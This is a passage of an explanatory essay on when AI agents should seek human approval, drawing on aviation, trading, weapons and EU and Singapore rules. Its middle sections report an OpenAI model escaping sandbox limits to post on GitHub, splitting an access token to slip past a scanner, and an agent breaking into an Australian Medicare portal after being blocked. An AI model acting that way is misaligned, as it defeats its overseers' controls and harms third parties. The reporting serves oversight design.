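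Real agents don't quite behave like this. A coding agent that breaks something may repair it after a test fails, so one mistake needn't ruin the task. Errors also cluster, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may then take fifty wrong actions. Counting each action as separate evidence is therefore risky. If the 3,000 clean actions came from 15 long tasks, the shop has seen only 15 trials, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that go wrong is about 18%.

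### When a good record stops counting

Rare, severe harm may not appear in the record. Suppose one action in 50,000 causes a loss of $1 million. The average loss is then $20 per action, enough to cancel the shop's entire gain from a sound refund. But there is a 94% chance that 3,000 actions will include no such loss. A record of this length gives some evidence about ordinary mistakes, but the shop has to rely on permissions, spending limits and backups to protect against the million-dollar loss.

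A new model version may fail on different cases, which makes the old version's record much less useful. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later. A shop with 20 refunds a day would need five months to collect 3,000, and might be using a different model by then. It can save time by running the new version on old requests, without issuing refunds, and comparing its decisions with the earlier ones. This tests only the kinds of request the shop has already seen.

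The work also changes, sometimes because the agent has more autonomy. The shop collected its record while an employee was reviewing refunds, so the record can't include any dishonest claims that arrive once the reviews stop. Success with $80 lamps doesn't show much about an $8,000 order, which may attract a different kind of fraud.

### Widening in stages

No single test can show that an agent is ready for more autonomy, so companies usually expand it step by step. A guide from GitLab, which sells software for developers, describes the usual order: the agent first suggests actions for a person to take, then acts after approval, and finally runs alone within limits while people handle the exceptions. GitLab recommends setting a required success rate over a stated number of cases before each change, but doesn't propose any numbers.

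It also recommends that once a step has passed its threshold, reviewers regularly ask why the agent hasn't been given more autonomy. That seems right for order lookups but is a poor default for large refunds, where reviewers may see no reason to wait only because the record is short.

The shop also needs a rule for narrowing autonomy, which should take effect much faster than the rule for widening it. If the agent pays even one refund that the policy clearly doesn't allow, the shop can restore approvals the same day and investigate. A false alarm means paying for a few days of reviews, but waiting for statistical proof could cost far more. After a new model version or a change in the returns policy, the agent could go back one stage until it has handled a fresh set of cases.

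People still have to check some of the agent's work after the shop stops requiring approval for it. Suppose the agent pays 100 refunds of $500 a day and an employee checks a random five of them. If the share of bad refunds jumps to 5%, she will take about four days on average to find one, even if she recognises every bad refund she checks. By then the shop will have lost about $10,000.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

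OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company narrowed an agent's autonomy and then widened it again. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, but this one often kept trying.

In one evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

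Another time, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Checks that examine one action at a time are badly suited to catching this kind of workaround.

OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the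 ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and has since been tuning the monitor to interrupt less.

This is staged autonomy with a working way to withdraw it, and OpenAI found the problems while few people had access. But OpenAI gives no counts for the replay, so nobody outside the company can calculate a bound from it. Its severity ratings also seem to depend partly on luck. One "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

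In its 20 July account, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That is less reassuring if the company is slow to notice such incidents. At the time, it did not yet know that one of its agents, possibly running on a different model, had broken into an Australian government website a month earlier.

### The Medicare portal

The agent was researching public medical spending as part of an internal test of its capabilities. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without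 a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government said the portal held only aggregated data. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had been blocked and had found a way around the blocks. The blocked attempts were an early sign of trouble, but nobody at OpenAI or in the government stopped the agent.

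| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
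| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. It took about 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A faster email would have shortened only the second delay. During the first, any count of the agent's failures would have omitted this one, so OpenAI's record looked better than it was.

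The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The government set up a task force to investigate the breach and check whether its network security could prevent similar ones. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the agent.

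## Why do different fields put the human in different places?

Airline pilots have to follow a machine's instruction to climb or descend, while many coding agents have to ask a person before they run a command. Both arrangements can be right, because where a person belongs depends mainly on how much time there is, how bad a wrong action would be, how bad it would be to do nothing, and whether the person knows something the machine doesn't. The formula for when to ask covers the first three. The person's knowledge affects how many bad actions they can catch.

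### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two aircraft are about to collide, it issues a climb command in one cockpit and a descend command in the other. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

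| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues a climb command in the Tupolev and a descend command in the Boeing |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
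| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system said to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed them to. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Pilots normally do what a controller tells them, but this controller had less information than TCAS. He was covering two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest. TCAS recalculated the time to the closest approach every second and had coordinated the two commands. The controller couldn't see those commands, because nobody had yet activated the link that would have sent them to the ground. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

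Controllers in Karlsruhe did know about the danger in time. They received an alarm about two minutes before the collision, but couldn't warn Zurich because none of their eleven attempts to phone got through.

The rules of the time partly conflicted on whether the controller or TCAS took priority. According to *Überlingen*, an article on the aviation website MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS commands precedence in November 2003. The case for this rule is strong because TCAS gives the two crews paired commands. If one crew follows its own judgement or a controller's instead, the other crew's correct manoeuvre can become the wrong one.

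TCAS decides what to do and the pilot has to carry it out, an arrangement that none of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describes well. But TCAS has this authority only briefly. At high altitude it issues its command about 35 seconds before the closest approach, and until then controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system acts without waiting for the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, and a system that waited for approval couldn't save an unconscious pilot. A conscious pilot can override it, which matters because fighter pilots sometimes fly very low on purpose. The system also acts so late that a pilot who had seen the ground would usually have pulled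 up already.

### Stopping a trading program, and stopping a market

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the US broker Knight Capital triggered a defective function in the program that sent its orders to the market. The program couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013). Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

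Nobody could have approved these orders one by one, since the program sent about 1,500 a second. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control just before orders left the firm, such as one comparing outgoing orders with those customers had placed. The program sent about 19,000 orders for every customer order, so a simple automatic limit, even a very generous one, would have stopped it.

Before trading began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error in the program, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes how orders kept going out after the market opened while technical staff looked for the fault. People were needed to find the cause, but a machine could have stopped the orders first. A mistaken stop would have delayed some customers' trades, a small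 harm compared with losing $10 million a minute.

Stock exchanges apply the same idea to a whole market. For most of the US trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous close halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall halts it for another 15. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A halt gives people time to find out what has happened and decide what their shares are worth.

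The trading halt works because everyone has to stop. If one fund paused alone, its shares would lose value while others sold. The halt hurts anyone who urgently needs to sell, but it shows that the time available isn't always fixed. The shop's one-hour hold on refunds also gives a person time to decide, whereas an aircraft can't stop in the air while its pilots think.

### The driver who has to look up

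At 70 miles an hour, a Level 3 car travels about 31 metres every second while the person in the driver's seat responds to a request to take over. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were reading when the request came typically needed about 6 seconds, or roughly 190 metres at that speed, and the slowest needed about 21 seconds, or roughly 650 metres. The situations weren't urgent, and people respond faster in an emergency, but a driver with her hands on the wheel may not yet understand what is happening.

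A driver may have knowledge the car lacks, such as what a police officer's hand signal means. But she can't use it until she has looked up and taken in the scene, so the car needs a safe way to continue without her. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car must bring itself to a stop if its driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop.

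### The Patriot crews of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

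That was more time than the pilots had at Überlingen, and a person was in the loop. But the battery's crew had almost no information that the computer lacked. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no full picture of the aircraft around them. The Tornado's identification signal had failed without the aircrew knowing, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of signal. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.

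The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

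The Defense Science Board (2005) examined this and two other friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots. In one, a Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft, bringing the deaths to three. In the other, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

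The problem was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Those nine missiles arrived amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and the system got only one in a million wrong, it would still have mistaken two friendly aircraft for missiles.

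The Board considered the Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol suitable for attacks by many missiles at once but poorly suited to this war, and called for more operator control. The best place for the human can therefore change from one war to another, even for the same weapon.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the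 weapon and the situation, and that human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

This flexibility makes it hard to tell when somebody has broken the rule. A Senate committee tried to make the rule more specific in June, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its draft law would require human supervision, a way to end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. That month, President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Australia's coalition partners use three different wordings, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

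### Agents in software, finance and medicine

Most AI agents work under easier conditions than a Patriot crew. A coding agent's file edits are easy to reverse, which favours letting it act and reviewing the result. The case for asking the user first is stronger when the agent is about to delete a live database, because a mistake may be permanent, waiting does little harm, and the user knows whether "clean up" was supposed to include the database. Auto mode's misses suggest that a machine often lacks that information.

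Finance has both kinds of case. A system that reads invoices, such as Lonkar's, can hold a doubtful invoice until a person checks it the next day. An agent that trades shares is closer to Knight's program and needs limits that work without anyone watching.

In medicine, delay can harm a patient, but the harm often takes days. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. Even if the doctors found no errors in those 250 and would have caught any, the system's error rate could be as high as 1.2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug and on how many patients would otherwise miss doses. A doctor may also notice a symptom that the patient didn't think to mention.

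*The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) proposes three zones for factory agents that order parts and schedule repairs. The agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk work, pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk is moderate, and escalates anything very risky or unfamiliar. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, and he gives no test results. But escalating unfamiliar work makes sense, because a person is most likely to know something useful when the agent's record contains no similar case.

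| Decision | Time available | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of doing nothing | What a person may know | Person's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid another airliner | About 35 seconds | A collision | A collision | Little that TCAS doesn't | Carries out the machine's command |
| Pull an F-16 up | A second or two | An interrupted manoeuvre | Pilot and aircraft lost | That the low flight is intended | Can override |
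| Stop a faulty trading program | Seconds | Delayed customer trades | About $10 million a minute at Knight | The cause of the fault | Sets limits beforehand, investigates afterwards |
| Halt a falling market | 15 minutes, created by the halt | Delayed sales | Panic selling | What the news means for prices | Decides during the pause |
| Take over from a car | About 10 seconds | A crash | A crash, unless the car can stop itself | What an unusual scene means, after looking up | Takes over if able |
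| Fire a Patriot (2003) | About a minute | Friendly aircrew killed | Battery crew possibly killed | The wider air picture, if connected | Decides whether to fire |
| Delete a live database | Usually hours | Data lost | Work delayed | What the user meant | Approves first |
| Pay an $8,000 refund | Hours | $8,000 | An annoyed customer | Whether the claim is believable | Approves first |
| Renew a prescription | Usually days | A patient harmed | Missed doses | Symptoms missing from the record | Reviews early cases |

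A person needs enough time to make a decision and enough knowledge for that decision to help. An agent's designer can sometimes provide more of both. For example, holding payments gives a shop employee time to decide, and access to the courier's records gives the employee a basis for disagreeing with the agent.

### Should nobody build fully autonomous agents?

A single rule for every field would make much of this analysis unnecessary, and Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues propose one in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They describe five levels of control, from a model whose output doesn't affect which steps a program takes to one that writes and runs new code. They then review agent products, company surveys, news and research, and consider how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including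 accuracy, privacy and safety.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people grow as a user gives up control, partly because errors compound over many steps. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that its developers never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can bring more help and efficiency, but they find no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. They prefer agents that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

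The first difficulty is how Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent. Their table of levels describes it as one that creates and runs new code. That includes ordinary coding agents, even one whose user approves every command, and most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues rated. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". Under that narrower definition, an agent that writes code inside a closed environment would be acceptable, as long as the environment contains it.

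They also mainly compare an agent that has more control with the same agent given less, but a company or a patient may need to compare the agent with a tired employee or with nobody. This objection has limits, because the F-16's system is useful without being fully autonomous in their sense. It performs one fixed manoeuvre and can't write new ones.

Mitchell and colleagues mention other opponents, who think full autonomy could help explain human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Some also argue that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-like abilities, would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

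Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is good evidence for keeping people involved when they have a second source of information and time to consult it. The Patriot crew had no second source and little time, and they shot down the Tornado even with a person in the loop.

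The rule seems right if it is read strictly, as a ban on agents that can remove the limits people set for them. The OpenAI model that split up an access token to get it past a scanner shows why such limits have to hold. But this reading permits nearly all the agents in the table above and doesn't determine which of their actions need approval.

### Approval for every irreversible action

Another possible rule is that a person must approve anything that can't be undone. This is a sensible starting point for deleting data or sending $8,000 abroad, because a short wait does little harm and a mistake may be permanent.

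Requiring a human to approve irreversible actions fails when waiting is irreversible too. The pilots at Überlingen had 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and doing nothing could have killed everyone, as could the wrong manoeuvre. If an intruder enters a server at three in the morning, disconnecting it loses some sales for good, but each minute of waiting for an engineer may put more customer records beyond recovery, so the agent should disconnect it without waiting.

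The rule also requires too many approvals. An email can't be unsent, so the shop's employee would have to approve every "your lamp is on its way" message. After enough of these, she would probably stop reading them and miss one that contains another customer's address.

People can keep control in urgent cases by deciding in advance what should happen. Aviation authorities decided what pilots should do long before any particular emergency, and a company can decide which signs of an intruder justify disconnecting a server. An agent can also take a smaller, reversible step until a person is available. For example, it might cut the server's internet connection but leave its files and programs untouched, so that an engineer can reconnect it in the morning. If an action isn't urgent and a mistake would be serious, a person should approve it first.

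### Control over outcomes instead of steps

Some people would let agents choose their own steps and have a person judge only the results. This avoids wearing reviewers out with repeated approval prompts, and suits work whose results are easy to inspect and reverse, such as a proposed code change that isn't yet in use.

Knight's outcome was easy to inspect as well, but by then the money was gone. Similarly, a person who discovers a leaked file the next day can't undo the leak. Some harmful outcomes also stay hidden. OpenAI took weeks to record the Medicare breach, and the report the agent was preparing wouldn't necessarily have shown how it got the data.

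Judging results can also reward bad methods. If an agent gets around a restriction to finish a task, a reviewer who sees only the finished work may approve it, and the next such workaround may do damage.

A better version has people set limits on the outcome beforehand and machines enforce them at every step. Knight could have set the most it was willing to risk and had its program stop automatically at that amount, without employees having to look at individual orders. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to stop or get further input from its operator if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area.

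Limits set in advance depend on the judgment of the people who set them. The Patriot's classification criteria were also set beforehand, and they were too broad. The shop can cap refunds easily because dollars are simple to count, but it would have trouble writing a limit for "don't embarrass a customer".

### Who gains from speed, and who pays for mistakes?

People can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about when it should ask, because the formula for when to ask uses a single figure for the loss from a bad action, and someone has to decide whose losses to include.

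People who agree on the facts can still disagree about when a human should review an agent's work, because they count different people's losses. In an invented example, an agent sends customers messages that are worth $20 each to a company, and 1% of them reveal private information. Each leak costs the company $50 in complaints and the customer $5,000. A human review costs $2, catches 80% of leaks and wrongly blocks 2% of sound messages. If the company counts only its own losses, review is worthwhile when the chance of a leak is above about 6%, so it sends the messages without review. If it counts the customer's losses too, the threshold falls to about 0.06%, and it should review every message.

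Making the company pay for the customer's loss would make the two answers agree, but only if the customer finds out about the leak and can prove where it came from. Some losses can't be repaid. The Patriot crew fired believing they were protecting their own lives, and the risk of a mistake fell on two airmen who had no say in the decision. A Patriot crew and a Tornado crew could agree on the odds of a mistake and still want different rules for firing.

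Inside a company, the person who sets the threshold may also be far from the consequences. Panigrahi argues that the managers who run a production line should set it, rather than software suppliers or IT departments, because neither of those knows what a false alarm or a missed fault costs on that line. The managers can estimate those costs better, but they may also have production targets to meet, while a machine operator bears the risk of injury. It would be fairer to give the operator a say as well.

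Some people also value a human decision for its own sake. About 30 countries and 165 organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Better technology or clearer laws might address their concerns about errors and accountability. The US government replies that automated targeting can be more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person can accept that argument and still support a ban.

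The Senate committee's draft law would flatly forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. One can defend the ban by citing false alarms such as the one in 1980, but it would apply however reliable the technology became.

Less extreme cases leave more room for choice. One patient may want a doctor to decide on her prescription even if the software makes fewer mistakes, while another may prefer the software because she doesn't want to explain herself to a stranger. A clinic can offer both. Automated driving can't be left to individual choice in the same way, because pedestrians are exposed to the cars whether or not they would have agreed to it.

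## What do laws and official guidance require?

When an AI agent makes a mistake, the company that set it up doesn't always bear the loss. A law can make the company take other people's losses into account. The EU has binding rules on human oversight of AI, although the main one doesn't apply until December 2027. The rules require that a person be able to step in, but they set no standard for how many harmful actions that person has to catch. Singapore has published more specific advice on agents, but it is voluntary.

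### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as judging whether someone can repay a loan or choosing whom to hire. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

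*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website with amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that rejects loan applications by itself should therefore have stricter oversight than one that drafts a rejection for an employee to check. But the article doesn't define levels of autonomy or match them to particular measures. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

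The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all. They need a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Reaching a safe state matters for agents because someone may stop them halfway through a job. A loan agent, for example, might have promised a customer money but not yet recorded the loan, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens to unfinished work.

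Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. This is a modest duty. Parasuraman and Manzey found that even training doesn't prevent the bias, so a warning may change very little.

The article requires oversight to be effective, so a warning alone should not be enough. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess this. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but somebody has to test the employee to learn whether she would press it when she should. The same paper notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific duties.

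The most concrete rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person recognises half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop three-quarters. The real figure would probably be lower, since two people are likely to be misled by the same faces. The rule also has a large exception, as it doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

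None of this applies yet. The Act was originally due to cover Annex III systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed that date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Neither the article nor the Commission's plain-language summary, which isn't legally binding, mentions agents, so companies have to work out how the text applies to software that may take hundreds of actions in one task.

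### Oversight of the system or of each action

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's discussion forum Futurium, argues that overseeing an agent as a whole can't satisfy Article 14. The post is a member's contribution, not Commission policy. Its author appears to be Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the argument in the comments. The post recommends an open-source oversight tool, which he identifies in the comments as Vaara, so he may have an interest in the post's conclusion.

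The post gives the example of an agent that can read, export and delete data. Each action passes a safety test by itself, but together they can amount to stealing the data and covering up the theft. Approving the model before launch wouldn't reveal this. The post therefore calls for a decision on every consequential action (allow it, deny it or send it to a person), recorded with a reason in a log that nobody can alter undetected. It also recommends giving risk scores with a range, because a score of 0.4 that could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 is a better reason to ask a person than a 0.4 that is accurate to within 0.05.

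Another member, remy wehrung, objects that the more important decision came earlier, when somebody gave one agent all three permissions, and that the company should first have to justify that choice. Wehrung also worries about constant checking, and notes that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send a small fraction to a person. He adds that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders must trust the company's claim that the permissions were reasonable. The two largely agree that a company needs to both justify the permissions and record what the agent does.

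Article 14 partly supports Sirkkavaara. Overseers must be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", which someone who sees only monthly averages can't do. But the article doesn't require a separate decision or a recorded reason for each action, and the stop button it describes halts the whole system. The post's claim that aggregate records can't be enough is an interpretation, and no court seems to have ruled on it. A check on each action would also have to take earlier actions into account.

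The two sides may be closer in practice than they appear. Rule-based checks add almost no delay, so a company that is unsure what Article 14 requires can record every action without slowing its system much. Having a human approve every action would be slower, but neither side is asking for that.

### When a person's part in a decision is real

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and already covers some agents. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side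 and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve them as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a bank a poor score for a woman, who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The EU court was also concerned that ruling otherwise would leave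 a gap in protection, since the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

For agents, this means that a decision can still fall under Article 22 even with a person at the end of the process. If a bank's agent recommends refusals and its loan officer nearly always agrees, the bank should expect a court to ask what the officer contributed. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, though, and a high rate of agreement could simply mean that the agent is usually right. The bank would have a better defence if it could show that the officer rejects bad recommendations.

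In September 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. How much the ban protects workers will depend on what a manager has to do before the decision counts as hers. A manager who sees only a worker's name and the AI's recommendation has little basis for disagreeing.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance is closer to the choices a company faces. IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

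IMDA advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Where a process is well understood, the agent should follow a written procedure instead of choosing every step. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have, and the company should have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement, adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which range from approving every action to only observing. It doesn't prescribe a level for any type of work.

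The January version of IMDA's guidance suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also add their own triggers, such as purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and clear, without long logs. For something as complex as a plan, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit it before the agent starts.

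IMDA's advice to keep requests short partly conflicts with the display experiment, where people approved more unsafe requests with the shortest prompt than with any other. IMDA also asks for context, so a company could follow its advice and still include the facts that helped in the experiment.

For monitoring, IMDA recommends automatic alerts, for example when an agent repeatedly fails to call a tool, and regular audits of whether human oversight works. Version 1.5 adds that companies can track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Both are easy to measure, but an override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. An approval after one second is a clearer warning sign when the request takes ten seconds to read.

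### A checkpoint before every financial action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, worked with financial companies on a proposal that resembles what Sirkkavaara wants. They published it on 3 July 2026 as Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers agents that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore.

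Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how the checkpoint works. The agent first submits a structured record of its proposed action, reasons and evidence. The system confirms that the agent is registered, then checks the action against the institution's own rules, which can come from laws, company policies or a customer's instructions. It then denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or "observes" it, which lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring. The system records every decision in a log that can't be edited without detection.

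SAFR puts a synchronous check before each action but leaves each institution to decide what the check enforces. One bank could escalate every payment above $1,000 and another only those above $100,000. SAFR is also not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

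Cost is one reason to leave the limits to each institution. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service AI agent. Pan argues that a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient may deserve a person's judgment, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. He says he asked a senior leader at a global bank whether an agent's mandate could change as conditions changed, and the leader replied that the question needed more analysis.

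### Standards work in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage in the spring of 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation invited organisations in finance, health care and education to sessions on the difficulties of deploying agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST's cybersecurity centre also released a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, or how a computer system identifies the agent making a request and determines what that agent may do.

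The concept paper deals more with permissions than with approval points. The sessions are meant to inform later standards and possible guidance, which could also cover monitoring and human approval. Neither project creates a duty, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary, although a customer can make them binding by contract.

### A loan agent in the EU

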